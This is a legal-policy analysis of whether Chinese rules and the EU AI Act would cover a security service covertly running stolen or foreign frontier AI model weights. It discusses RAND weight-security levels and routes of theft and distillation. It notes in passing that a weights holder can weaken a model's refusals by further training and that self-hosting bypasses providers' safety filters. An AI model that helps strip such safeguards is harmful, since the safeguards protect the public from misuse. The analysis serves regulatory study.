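# Whether national AI regulation reaches covert use of foreign AI models by security services

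## The question, the four tests and the four cases

AI laws regulate the companies and public bodies that develop, sell or use artificial intelligence. The scope of most of these laws does not include the state's own security services, meaning the bodies that do intelligence, internal security and military intelligence work, and the contractors who act for them. China's measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, and the European Union's AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses.

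When a security service buys an AI system in the ordinary way, it leaves traces such as a contract, an invoice and a supplier who knows the customer. It leaves far fewer if it secretly runs a model stolen from a foreign developer. The question is whether any authority in the service's own country would ever review that use. The answer depends partly on what AI laws cover and partly on who could find out.

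### What a copy of the weights allows

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model produces useful output. The finished weights fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable computers. For frontier models, the most capable of their time, the file runs to terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research organisation. This helps the defender a little, because large transfers are easier to notice. But the weights are still a single digital object. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with a laboratory's know-how, which is scattered across source code, documents, experiments and people's heads. Someone who takes the weights can run the model without most of that know-how.

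Ordinary customers of a closed model never receive its weights. They send requests to servers that the developer controls, usually through an account, so the developer can see who is using the model and cut them off. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls among its defences against chemical and biological weapons misuse. If a copy of the weights runs on someone else's server, the developer cannot monitor or filter requests, and there is no customer account to close. The copy keeps the model's trained tendency to decline certain requests, but the holder can weaken it with further training.

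RAND names only two things that a thief still needs, the model's architecture and computing power. The architecture is the structure that the weights fit into, and it may be possible to infer it from the weights. As for computing power, RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost under half a US cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Four tokens make about three words, so processing a billion words of intercepted messages would cost less than $7,000 at that rate. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Prices have changed since, and a service would also have to get hold of the hardware, but running a finished model remains far cheaper than making one.

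A lawful example from July 2026 shows what changes when the user holds the weights. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wanted to use frontier models to analyse the logs of an attack on its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, on its own machines. This avoided the filters and kept sensitive data within the company, two benefits that an intelligence analyst with a list of targets would also want.

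### Four ways to come by a foreign model

A security service can license a model and use it with the developer's consent, either through the developer's servers or "on premises", where the service runs the model itself. Even on premises, there is a contract and the developer knows that the customer exists.

A security service can also use an open-weight model. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) explains that developers of these models put the weights online for anyone to download. The download is lawful if the user follows the licence terms, and it leaves little trace. In a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy. Much of that use was hard to track, the report found, even though the users are businesses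 with no particular reason to hide it.

Distillation means training a new model on another model's outputs. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of the practice. RAND counts distillation among the ways attackers can get at a model's weights, since its study covers mimicking a model as well as copying it. For legal purposes, it is better to treat distillation separately from theft, because whoever distils a model creates new weights and so is legally more like a developer than like the holder of someone else's file.

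Theft means copying a model's weights without the developer's consent. RAND catalogued 38 attack routes in nine categories, from unpatched software and bribed employees to armed break-ins. The model still counts as stolen if the security service running it got the copied weights from an allied agency or a criminal broker.

The routes differ in the evidence they leave outside the security service. Licensing leaves a contract with the developer, and distillation leaves many queries in the developer's logs. An undetected theft may leave no evidence outside the service, which makes it the hardest of the four for a reviewer to discover.

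### How real the premise is

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. The nearest precedents are leaks, of which RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, that irreversibly released a leading model of its time: Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both files ended up on the open internet, whereas a spy agency would have kept them secret. In autumn 2026, the US congressman Ro Khanna wrote to five leading developers asking for everything they knew about adversaries' attempts to obtain weights. *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026), a report on the letters from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, described direct theft of complete weights as still fairly rare but gave no example.

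This may not be reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A successful theft of weights would probably stay secret too, and the developer might not know of it either.

The developers' defences are better evidence. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI stand at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale of security for model weights. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, Reuters via The Jerusalem Post). RAND defines each level by the attackers that a system at that level should be able to stop.

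| Level | Attacks that the system should stop | Who might carry them out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Skilled individuals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| 3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Leading state-sponsored groups, many of the world's intelligence agencies |
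| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | The most capable states, in a handful of operations |

The distinction between levels 3 and 4 matters most here because RAND includes "many intelligence agencies across the world" among the attackers that a level 3 laboratory is not built to keep out. The danger therefore does not come only from China or another great power. A competent service in a mid-sized European state could plausibly belong to this group. A laboratory also cannot simply buy level 5 security, the highest on the scale. RAND judged it unachievable in 2024, and a first revision of a standard for it, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026.

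Anthropic disputes the assessment. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of the Financial Times article, reports the company's objection that RAND made its assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair complaint about method, but it does less to rebut the conclusion. Faisal also cites an August risk report in which Anthropic treats sophisticated insiders, and state attackers with previously unknown software flaws, as out of scope for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets that bar.

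The companies act as if the threat is current. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for roles that monitor its own staff. Anthropic also told investors that people had been applying for its jobs under false identities. Planting a candidate is one of RAND's 38 routes.

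The theft is hypothetical, but it requires only a capable agency that wants a particular file and a developer whose defences were not designed to stop such an agency.

### Regulators and oversight bodies

Two kinds of authority might review a security service's use of AI. One is a regulator, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, which enforces AI law on those who make, supply or use AI systems. Its powers come from that law, so it generally has nothing to enforce where the law does not apply. It learns about the market from filings, incident reports, complaints and inspections, nearly all of which depend on the people it supervises operating openly. It can typically order changes, impose fines or take a product off the market.

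An oversight body, such as the Dutch committee that reviews the country's two intelligence services, checks whether intelligence agencies act lawfully. It examines agencies rather than technologies, and it usually has access to secret files and the staff who wrote them. It may therefore be able to see a stolen model that no regulator could. But it judges agencies against intelligence law, which may not cover AI models or where they come from, and some oversight bodies can only report and recommend.

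The AI regulator tends to have the relevant expertise but no access to the security services, while the oversight body tends to have access but lack the relevant rules. Even if an AI law doesn't mention the services, another body may be able to examine their use of foreign models. An oversight committee won't necessarily do so, however.

### The four tests

For an authority to review the covert use of a stolen model, four things have to be true.

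The scope test is whether a rule covers the use at all. A law may explicitly exclude national security, or it may unintentionally leave out the use because its definitions apply only where there is a product, a customer or a member of the public.

The authority test is whether anyone has the legal power to enforce that rule against this service. A duty can legally bind an agency even when no official has the power to enter its premises, demand its records or question its staff.

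The knowledge test is whether the enforcer would learn of the use. This is a minor matter for most regulated products, but it may well be the hardest of the four tests here, because the service is hiding its use of the model from the developer and foreign governments, and such secrecy tends to keep out domestic reviewers too. The enforcer would have to find out through an inspection of the service's systems, an internal report, a whistleblower or a warning from abroad.

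The remedy test is whether the authority could stop or change the use. An order to delete the weights would pass easily. A confidential letter to a minister might pass, depending on what the minister is obliged to do with it.

Review is possible only when all four tests are met. Suppose an AI law plainly covers intelligence agencies but leaves enforcement to a consumer regulator whose staff have no security clearance. That law passes the test of scope but fails the test of knowledge. Or suppose an oversight committee can open any file in the agency, but its statute confines it to checking interception warrants. The committee might find the stolen model but have no mandate to comment on it.

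One authority need not meet all four tests. An oversight body might discover the model and a court might order its deletion, but the law must then also let the oversight body pass secret information to the court.

The tests concern how a security service runs the model more than the break-in that produced the copy. A state may authorise its spies to hack foreign companies, but whether it did so is a separate legal question from whether anyone supervises how the service later uses the copied model.

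### The four cases

Four invented cases show where the tests give different results. In each, the model was copied without its American developer's consent, and the service uses it for ordinary intelligence work such as translating, searching and summarising intercepted messages.

In the in-house case, which is the baseline, the intelligence service of an EU member state runs the stolen model on its own servers for its own analysts. Nobody sells anything, and no outsider has access to the system.

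In the Chinese case, a Chinese security organ does the same thing. Only the legal system changes, so the comparison can separate the effects of a particular statute from the effects of secrecy itself.

In the contractor case, a private company hosts the model for the EU service and may not know where the file came from. The company has employees, premises and perhaps other customers, and is the kind of business AI regulators are used to dealing with. Much will depend on whether the service's exclusion from AI law also covers the company.

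In the police case, the EU service lends the model to its country's police, who use it in criminal investigations. AI law may regulate this use even where it does not cover intelligence work. The results may also enter a case file, where a defence lawyer can ask how the police got them.

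## Rules that cover only services offered to the public: China

In the Chinese case, the security organ running the stolen model in-house might be the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, or an army unit. The most obvious rules that might limit such use are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August.

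### What the Interim Measures cover

Article 2 sets the scope of the Measures in three paragraphs. An English version appears in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a database copy of an unofficial translation. The first paragraph applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide the public in mainland China with services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content. Under the second, other state rules take precedence for uses such as news publishing and film production. The third exempts industry associations, enterprises, education and research institutions, public cultural bodies, related professional bodies "etc." if they develop or use the technology without offering generative AI services to the mainland public.

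Article 22 defines "generative AI technology" as models and related technologies that can generate content, so a stolen language model qualifies. A "provider" is an organisation or individual that uses this technology to provide generative AI services, including through a programming interface (API), and a "user" is one that uses those services to generate content. But Article 2 reserves the term "generative AI services" for services to the public. An organisation that runs a model only for itself is therefore not a provider, and nearly all the duties in the Measures fall on providers.

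Some of those duties would be hard to meet with a stolen model. Under Article 7, providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources and must not infringe intellectual property rights. Because the article governs training, it clearly covers a provider who fine-tunes a stolen model, but it less clearly covers one who runs the model unaltered. Under Article 19, providers must cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities.

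Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing (registering details of the system with the regulator), but only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define this phrase. The legal blog Inside Privacy (2023) predicted, based on other Chinese rules, that regulators would concentrate on services such as forums, chat rooms and public accounts. Filing has since become routine. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that 48 new services and 46 applications or functions completed the procedures in January and February 2026. An intelligence system whose output is read only by cleared analysts has no comparable influence on public opinion.

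The rules depend on where a service is provided from and whom it reaches more than on where its model was made, so an American model running on a server in Beijing is, for these purposes, a domestic system. Under Article 20, if a service provided from outside mainland China breaks Chinese rules, the CAC notifies other agencies, which take "technical measures" against it. Inside Privacy reads this as a power to block foreign services but not to audit them, and finds nothing in the Measures that forbids Chinese companies from using them. *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, adds that a Chinese company that builds a foreign service into its own public product must comply with the Measures itself.

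### How the scope narrowed in 2023

The CAC published a draft in April 2023, three months before the final text. In DigiChina's translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), hosted by Stanford University, the draft applies to the research, development and use of generative AI products as well as to the provision of services to the public. On that reading, the draft would have covered a security organ's private system, and it contained no exemption for such a system.

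The Chinese sentence, which DigiChina prints below the translation, is probably narrower than the translation. It puts two conditions side by side, developing or using generative AI products and serving the mainland public, and the natural reading is that both must hold. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reads the draft this way, as does Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI* (2023). The law firm Zhong Lun's *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》* makes the point explicitly, saying that the word "public" seems to leave out internal use, research and use in production. So the draft may never have covered private systems, although its wording left room for argument.

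Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a marked-up comparison of the draft and final measures, shows that the drafters removed the reference to developing products, kept only the use of the technology to serve the public, and added the exemption. Duan and colleagues trace these changes to public comments and expected them to reassure companies that wanted AI for internal purposes such as efficiency. Neither they nor PwC mention intelligence agencies. The security services seem to have benefited from a concession that the drafters made to business.

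The final text also softened other parts of the draft. The draft required a security assessment before any generative AI product served the public, but the final text requires one only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. It also dropped a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The draft had prohibited providers of generative AI products or services from illegally obtaining, disclosing or using commercial secrets, which could have covered stolen model weights. The final text has a more general requirement to protect commercial secrets.

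The draft made providers responsible for the lawful origin of their training data. The final July version also made them responsible for the lawful origin of the foundation models they use, but it made clear that people who run a model privately need not follow this rule.

### Who counts as the public

The Measures do not define "the public", and Inside Privacy expected regulators to decide case by case. A company's internal tool is exempt because the exemption names enterprises. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, confirm in their overview of Chinese AI rules, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, that research and internal use remain outside the Measures. It is less clear whether the Measures cover a company that sells only to other organisations. In 2023, Zhong Lun wanted the regulator to clarify this, and the answer matters for a firm that hosts a model on behalf of a security organ. A single government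 customer is hardly "the public" in the ordinary sense, but the Measures do not settle the question.

The exemption does not mention ministries, but a ministry's internal assistant still falls outside the Measures because the first paragraph of Article 2 covers only services to the public. Guidance from October 2025, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2026), requires government departments to comply with the Interim Measures when they provide services based on large AI models. The sentence does not add "to the public", so one could argue that it also covers services to a ministry's own staff. The Beijing Lawyers Association's *政务领域人工智能技术合作合规指南* (2025), a voluntary guide for Party and government bodies, similarly counts both officials and citizens among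 the people an AI system serves. More likely, the guidelines remind departments of the Measures where these already apply, since a guidance document is a weak basis for widening a regulation that its drafters deliberately narrowed.

The Measures would cover a police chatbot that answers citizens' questions. They contain no exception for state bodies that serve the public, so the police force would become a provider with a duty to use a lawfully sourced model. If a security organ supplied a stolen model for the chatbot and the police fine-tuned it, Article 7 would apply. The CAC could act, but Article 16 divides supervision among several departments, including public security, so the police would be helping to supervise themselves.

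A security organ's private analysis system is at the other extreme. Its output goes to analysts and their superiors. The Measures regulate services provided to an audience. The system may process messages from a great many ordinary people under surveillance, but they are not its audience because they receive nothing from the model.

A state organ does not need the exemption for a system with no public users, because the first paragraph of Article 2 does not cover such a system. The exemption lists enterprises, research institutions and cultural bodies but not state organs, and one could argue that the drafters meant to keep state organs inside the rules, but an exemption only matters to those the rule would otherwise cover. PwC also concludes that non-public services fall outside the Measures whether or not the provider is one of the listed types. It criticises the wording as imprecise and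 suspects that the list may leave room for separate laws on those types of body. The list may not be closed. In the official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), it ends with 等, which usually means "and others" but can also just mark the end of a list.

The Measures contain no national security exclusion, and the security organs do not need one for their internal work because the Measures cover only services offered to the public. If an organ began offering such a service, that limit would no longer exempt it, whereas a national security exclusion still could.

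### The other AI rules

Six other sets of rules, one still a draft, make up most of the rest of Chinese AI regulation. The table is based on the overview by 解 and colleagues.

| Rules | In force from | Whom they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic recommendation | March 2022 | Services that use algorithms to push online information to users |
| Deep synthesis (AI-made media) | January 2023 | Providers of online information services that use it, and their technical suppliers |
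| Labelling of AI-generated content | September 2025 | Providers of content generation services, and platforms that spread the content |
| Ethics review (trial) | March 2026 | Universities, research and medical institutions, and companies engaged in AI science and technology |
| Human-like interaction | July 2026 | Providers of emotional interaction services to the public |
| Digital humans | Draft of April 2026 | Providers of virtual-human information services to the public |

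Most of these rules are written for cases where someone outside the organisation receives a service or sees its content. The labelling rules, for example, exist so that people can tell when content is machine-generated. An internal intelligence summary raises no such concern, and under the Beijing lawyers' guide, labels are needed only where a government body supplies AI content to the public. The public-service condition dates from 2023, and the CAC used it again in its December 2025 draft on human-like AI, reproduced in Huanqiu's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), and kept it in the final rules.

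The ethics review measures are the exception, since they apply to an institution's AI work whether or not the public uses the result. Universities, research institutes and similar bodies must set up ethics committees and report on their work every year. Outside experts must re-examine three types of high-risk project, including highly autonomous decision systems for safety-sensitive settings. State organs are not covered, but a research institute or company that adapted a stolen model for a security organ could be. Even then, software for translating and searching messages does not obviously fit any of the high-risk types, and an ethics committee would have little reason to investigate where the weights came from.

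The October 2025 guidelines come closer to covering the security agencies. The CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, wrote them for government departments at all levels, a phrase wide enough to include the Ministry of State Security. For general tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents, departments should use only models that have been filed with the cyberspace authorities. The holder of a stolen model could hardly file it, so a department that followed this advice would not use one for these tasks. For specialised tasks, including support for law enforcement, departments may train their own models. The guidelines also recommend logging use and auditing the logs regularly.

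The Beijing lawyers turned the advice on filed models into a contract template, with a blank for the base model's name and filing number. In ordinary government procurement, that would require a supplier to state the model's origin in writing. But the lawyers' guide is optional, and the text of the official guidelines calls them a "basic reference". The guidelines name no inspector and set no penalty for breaches. They leave classified systems to the national secrecy authority.

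A general AI law might fill the gap, but China has not passed one. PwC noted in 2023 that an AI law was on the legislative plan of the State Council, China's cabinet. The law was still pending in May 2026, when MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported plans to speed it up. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the laws that the legislature adopted on 6 November 2026. They deal with corruption, public-interest litigation, Antarctica and water, among other subjects, but none is a general AI law.

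The rules have these limits even though the CAC is an active regulator. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign against AI abuses dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. The campaign covered products and content that the regulator could find online.

### Cybersecurity and secrecy law

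The Cybersecurity Law is not limited to services offered to the public. The legislature amended it in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), Article 2 covers the construction, operation, maintenance and use of networks in mainland China. Article 76 defines a network as a system of computers and related equipment that handles information, and counts its owners and managers as network operators. A ministry's server room fits these definitions, so the law covers the machines on which a stolen model would run.

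China's amended Cybersecurity Law contains much less about the model itself. The new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, a law firm's summary, describes these as policy and regulatory goals. They create no duty that an agency could break by running a particular model.

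Article 29 looks more likely to apply. It forbids any individual or organisation from illegally intruding into other people's networks, stealing network data, or knowingly helping others do so. Since "network data" includes electronic data stored on a network, weights on a developer's server would qualify. Where the conduct is not a crime, the police can detain people for up to 15 days and fine an organisation up to 1 million yuan, about $147,000. But the ban covers stealing the weights and helping to steal them, not using them afterwards. It may also not cover a break-in by a security organ if Chinese law authorised the operation, since the intrusion would then not be illegal.

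A company that hosts the model would be under legal pressure to cooperate. Article 30 requires network operators to give technical support to the police and national security agencies for lawful work on national security and crime. The National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017 and amended in 2018, places a general duty on organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. It also requires intelligence agencies to supervise their own staff and allows anyone to report abuses of power, but it creates no independent inspector.

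The State Council's network data security regulations, *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024), in force since January 2025, also cover the processing of network data in mainland China whether or not the public receives a service. They matter more for the intercepted messages than for the model. The Data Security Law, one of the statutes they are based on, leaves data processing that involves state secrets to secrecy law.

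An inspection seems most plausible under secrecy law. Article 78 of the Cybersecurity Law requires networks that handle state secrets to follow the secrecy rules as well. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection oversees those rules, and the 2025 guidelines also defer to it on classified systems. Its concern is leaks, and an unfamiliar foreign model could contain a backdoor, so a careful inspector would want to know where the model came from. If a colleague had copied it from an American company, the inspector might ask for more security testing. But the State Secrets Law protects China's secrets, which do not include an American company's model weights.

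The Cybersecurity Law may allow the CAC to inspect the Ministry of State Security, but the power would be hard to use. Article 9 gives the CAC overall coordination and supervision of cybersecurity, while the telecommunications authorities, the police and other agencies are responsible within their own fields. Under Article 72, when a state agency neglects the security of its government networks, a higher-level agency "or the relevant agency" orders it to correct the problem and disciplines the people responsible. The CAC might count as a "relevant agency", but it has the same rank as the ministry, and Chinese state bodies of equal rank cannot normally give each other binding orders. The ministry also took no part in making the AI rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) lists the Ministry of Public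 Security among its issuing agencies, but not the Ministry of State Security.

The army is a clearer case because Article 79 leaves the security of military networks to separate rules from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The CAC therefore could not rely on the ordinary cybersecurity regime to inspect those networks.

### Control by the Party and the army

A defender of the Chinese system could reply that an agency no regulator can inspect still answers to the Communist Party, which stands above both the ministries and the army. Article 3 of the Cybersecurity Law puts cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) notes that the CAC is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic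 of China*, a guide to Chinese legislation, lists that office among the law's principal drafters. In its Party role, the CAC may have more influence over a ministry than its formal rank suggests.

Superiors also have advantages over an outside committee. They can see a file without a court order and end a project or a career with one instruction. Party investigators have pursued officials in the Ministry of State Security before. Ma Jian, a former vice-minister, received a life sentence in 2018 for bribery and other crimes. Party leaders would have a motive to examine AI systems as well, since reliance on an American model with unknown flaws conflicts with China's policy of technological self-reliance.

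This argument is serious and probably holds for unauthorised use. If a provincial security bureau bought stolen weights from a criminal broker without telling Beijing, its superiors might well find out, object to the risk and shut the system down.

Review by superiors works much less well if they approved the theft or wanted the results. They would then be reviewing their own decision, and would probably care about security, loyalty and usefulness rather than whether the agency had a legal right to the model. Ma Jian's case shows that Party discipline can reach a senior intelligence official for corruption, but it is weak evidence that anyone checks the software intelligence officers use. The public rules show who may give orders to the ministry and the army, but give superiors no standard for judging a stolen model. A secret directive might supply one, but outsiders could not tell whether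 it existed or whether anyone followed it.

### The Chinese case, test by test

China's AI rules do not cover a security service's covert use of a foreign model. The Interim Measures do not apply to a system with no public users, and the related AI rules either have the same limit or apply to other kinds of organisation. Cybersecurity and secrecy laws cover the servers and the secrets stored on them. These laws could require an agency to secure a stolen model, but they do not clearly require it to stop using one.

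The CAC has no evident power to inspect the Ministry of State Security for covert use of a foreign AI model, and military networks fall under separate rules. The ministry's superiors, the secrecy authority and, for the army, the Central Military Commission do have power over the systems. They could use it to examine the model, but they would do so for their own reasons.

A regulator would find it nearly impossible to learn that a security organ was using a foreign model. The organ files nothing, and the public cannot complain about a service it never sees. Article 15 of the Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report acts that endanger cybersecurity and entitles whistleblowers to confidentiality, but an analyst who reported a classified system to the CAC would risk prosecution for leaking state secrets. Article 23 requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months, so there may be a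 record of the model's use, but only someone inside the system could read it. The organ's superiors may know because they approved the project, and a secrecy inspector might come across the model by chance.

The remedy test shows the same split between what the published rules provide and what a superior could order. The strongest order in the Interim Measures themselves, even against a provider that serves the public, is to suspend the service, and they do not mention deleting a model. A superior could order deletion, but Chinese law gives the American developer no obvious way to demand that order and, as far as the published rules go, the superior has no duty to give it.

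## Market concepts in the EU AI Act and a model used only in-house

China's Interim Measures do not cover a private intelligence system because it provides no service to anyone outside the organisation. The EU AI Act has no such condition. Article 2(3) excludes national security activity, but the exclusion matters only for uses that the Act would otherwise cover, and it may not protect a contractor or a police force that uses the same model. The first question is therefore whether, without the exclusion, the Act's ordinary rules would cover a security service that runs a stolen model in-house.

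### Supplying, putting into service and using

The Act follows the pattern of EU product safety law, in which duties usually begin when a product reaches the market. Article 2(1) lists whom the Act covers, and three entries matter here. Point (a) covers providers, wherever they are based, that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the Union market or put AI systems into service in the Union. Point (b) covers deployers in the Union. Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union if someone uses their system's output in the Union.

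A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, so any frontier language model qualifies. According to a European Commission FAQ, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The file of stolen weights is a model, and the software analysts use to query it is a system.

*Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the other definitions. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the Union market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or for the supplier's own use in the Union. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into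 service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A public authority can be a provider or a deployer.

Unlike the Chinese rules, the Act covers systems put into service for a provider's "own use". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirm that putting into service includes developing and deploying a system in-house. In one example, a public authority builds a scoring system to predict fraud among people who receive a household allowance. The authority puts the system into service by deploying it, although it sells nothing and no member of the public operates the system. An organisation that builds and uses a system is both its provider and its deployer. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what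 the Act means, but on this point they follow the text closely. Without the national security exclusion, the Act would clearly cover an intelligence service that had built its own analysis system from scratch.

### Pistillo on internal deployment

The fullest treatment of in-house use is Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), which concerns AI companies rather than security services. Pistillo asks whether the Act covers models and systems that their developers use without releasing them. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did. Pistillo treats the question as open because the Act never mentions internal deployment, whereas California's law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53, does so explicitly.

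The most direct argument for coverage relies on the term "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use. The Act does not define "supply", but related EU laws equate it with making something available. A company that makes a system available to its own staff in the Union is therefore supplying it for its own use. The definition of an AI system also does not distinguish between users inside and outside the organisation. Under the Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules, which Pistillo cites, a product is put into service when the end user in the Union first uses it.

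It is harder to argue that in-house use counts as "placing on the market". Pistillo borrows from the EU's deforestation regulation, under which "in the course of a commercial activity" can include use in a trader's own business. On that reading, a company could place a system on the market by giving it to its employees. Pistillo concedes that this strains the natural meaning of the phrase and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The reading is even less likely to cover an intelligence service, which has no business in which to use the system.

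The deployer route in point (b) is simpler. Deploying a system means using it, and the definition does not limit the kind of use. The user must be in the Union, but the developer can be anywhere. Pistillo's remaining route, through point (c), matters mainly when the system runs abroad.

### The research exceptions

Pistillo tests these arguments against two exceptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts a system or model built and put into use solely for scientific research. The Act does not define scientific research, but recital 25, part of its explanatory preamble, contrasts it with product-oriented research. Pistillo uses REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to help clarify the boundary because it makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means work in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale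 production.

By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to see whether safety training removes it would count as scientific, but finding ways to use a company's graphics processors more efficiently would not. Pistillo admits that size is an awkward criterion, since the Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific project and EU data protection law sets no size limit on research. A security service would fail any version of the test, because the developer made the stolen model as a commercial product and the analysts use it to read intercepted messages.

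Article 2(8) is more useful to a security service that has stolen a model. It exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. A security service that had just obtained the weights could therefore spend months looking for backdoors and measuring the model's capabilities outside the scope of the Act. The exemption ends when operational use begins. The European Commission says it also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, such as a municipality trying out facial recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival. A security service that fed current intercepts into the model and acted on the results could hardly claim the exemption.

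### Why duties on models are harder to trigger

The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms, such as to public health or security. These duties are harder to trigger than the duties on systems, though they seem well suited to the misuse of a frontier model. Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting into service only for systems. A general-purpose model comes under the Act when its provider places it on the market, and an organisation that only runs a model internally can argue that it has not done this.

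Pistillo's main reply relies on recital 97. Under that recital, if a provider integrates its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Most internal use would then count, since a model is of little use without software around it. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be perverse, because the Act would cover in-house systems built on narrow, weaker models but exempt those built on the most capable ones. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises the first version of the analysis, lists the wording on general-purpose models among the possible objections to coverage. The 2026 revision of the analysis includes that wording in the case for coverage.

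The reply's weakness is that it depends on a recital. Recitals can guide the reading of an article but cannot override it, as Pistillo says about a different recital. Recital 97 also contains an exception for an organisation that uses its own model for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. A company's drafting assistant might qualify, but a system for reading people's private messages would not, since it affects their rights whether or not they find out.

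### Whether a thief is a provider

Pistillo defines internal deployment as use by the organisation that developed the model, which does not cover use of a stolen model, and the Commission's guidelines do not discuss stolen models. The following analysis is therefore an inference from the wording of the Act, and a court might disagree.

A security service that copied a model's weights neither developed the model nor had it developed, even if it paid someone to steal them. Recital 97 does not change this, because it concerns a provider's "own model", which does not naturally describe a stolen copy. The duties on general-purpose models therefore probably do not bind the service. The American developer remains the model's provider and, if it has placed the model on the EU market, keeps its own duties, including incident reporting, but these do not make the service answerable for its copy.

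Altering the model could change this. The Act sets no threshold for how much work counts as developing a model. A little extra training to weaken the model's refusals or teach it military jargon would hardly be enough, but extensive retraining might be. The service could then more plausibly be said to have developed the model it was using inside its own system, and recital 97 would begin to apply. The case that the service has taken on a provider's duties grows stronger the more it changes a stolen model.

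The position is different for the AI system built around the model. Before analysts can question the model, someone has to add an interface, connect it to the store of intercepted messages and decide who may use it. A security service that does this has developed an AI system, even though someone else made the most valuable part. It puts the system into service for its own use when its analysts start using it, and is therefore probably the system's provider.

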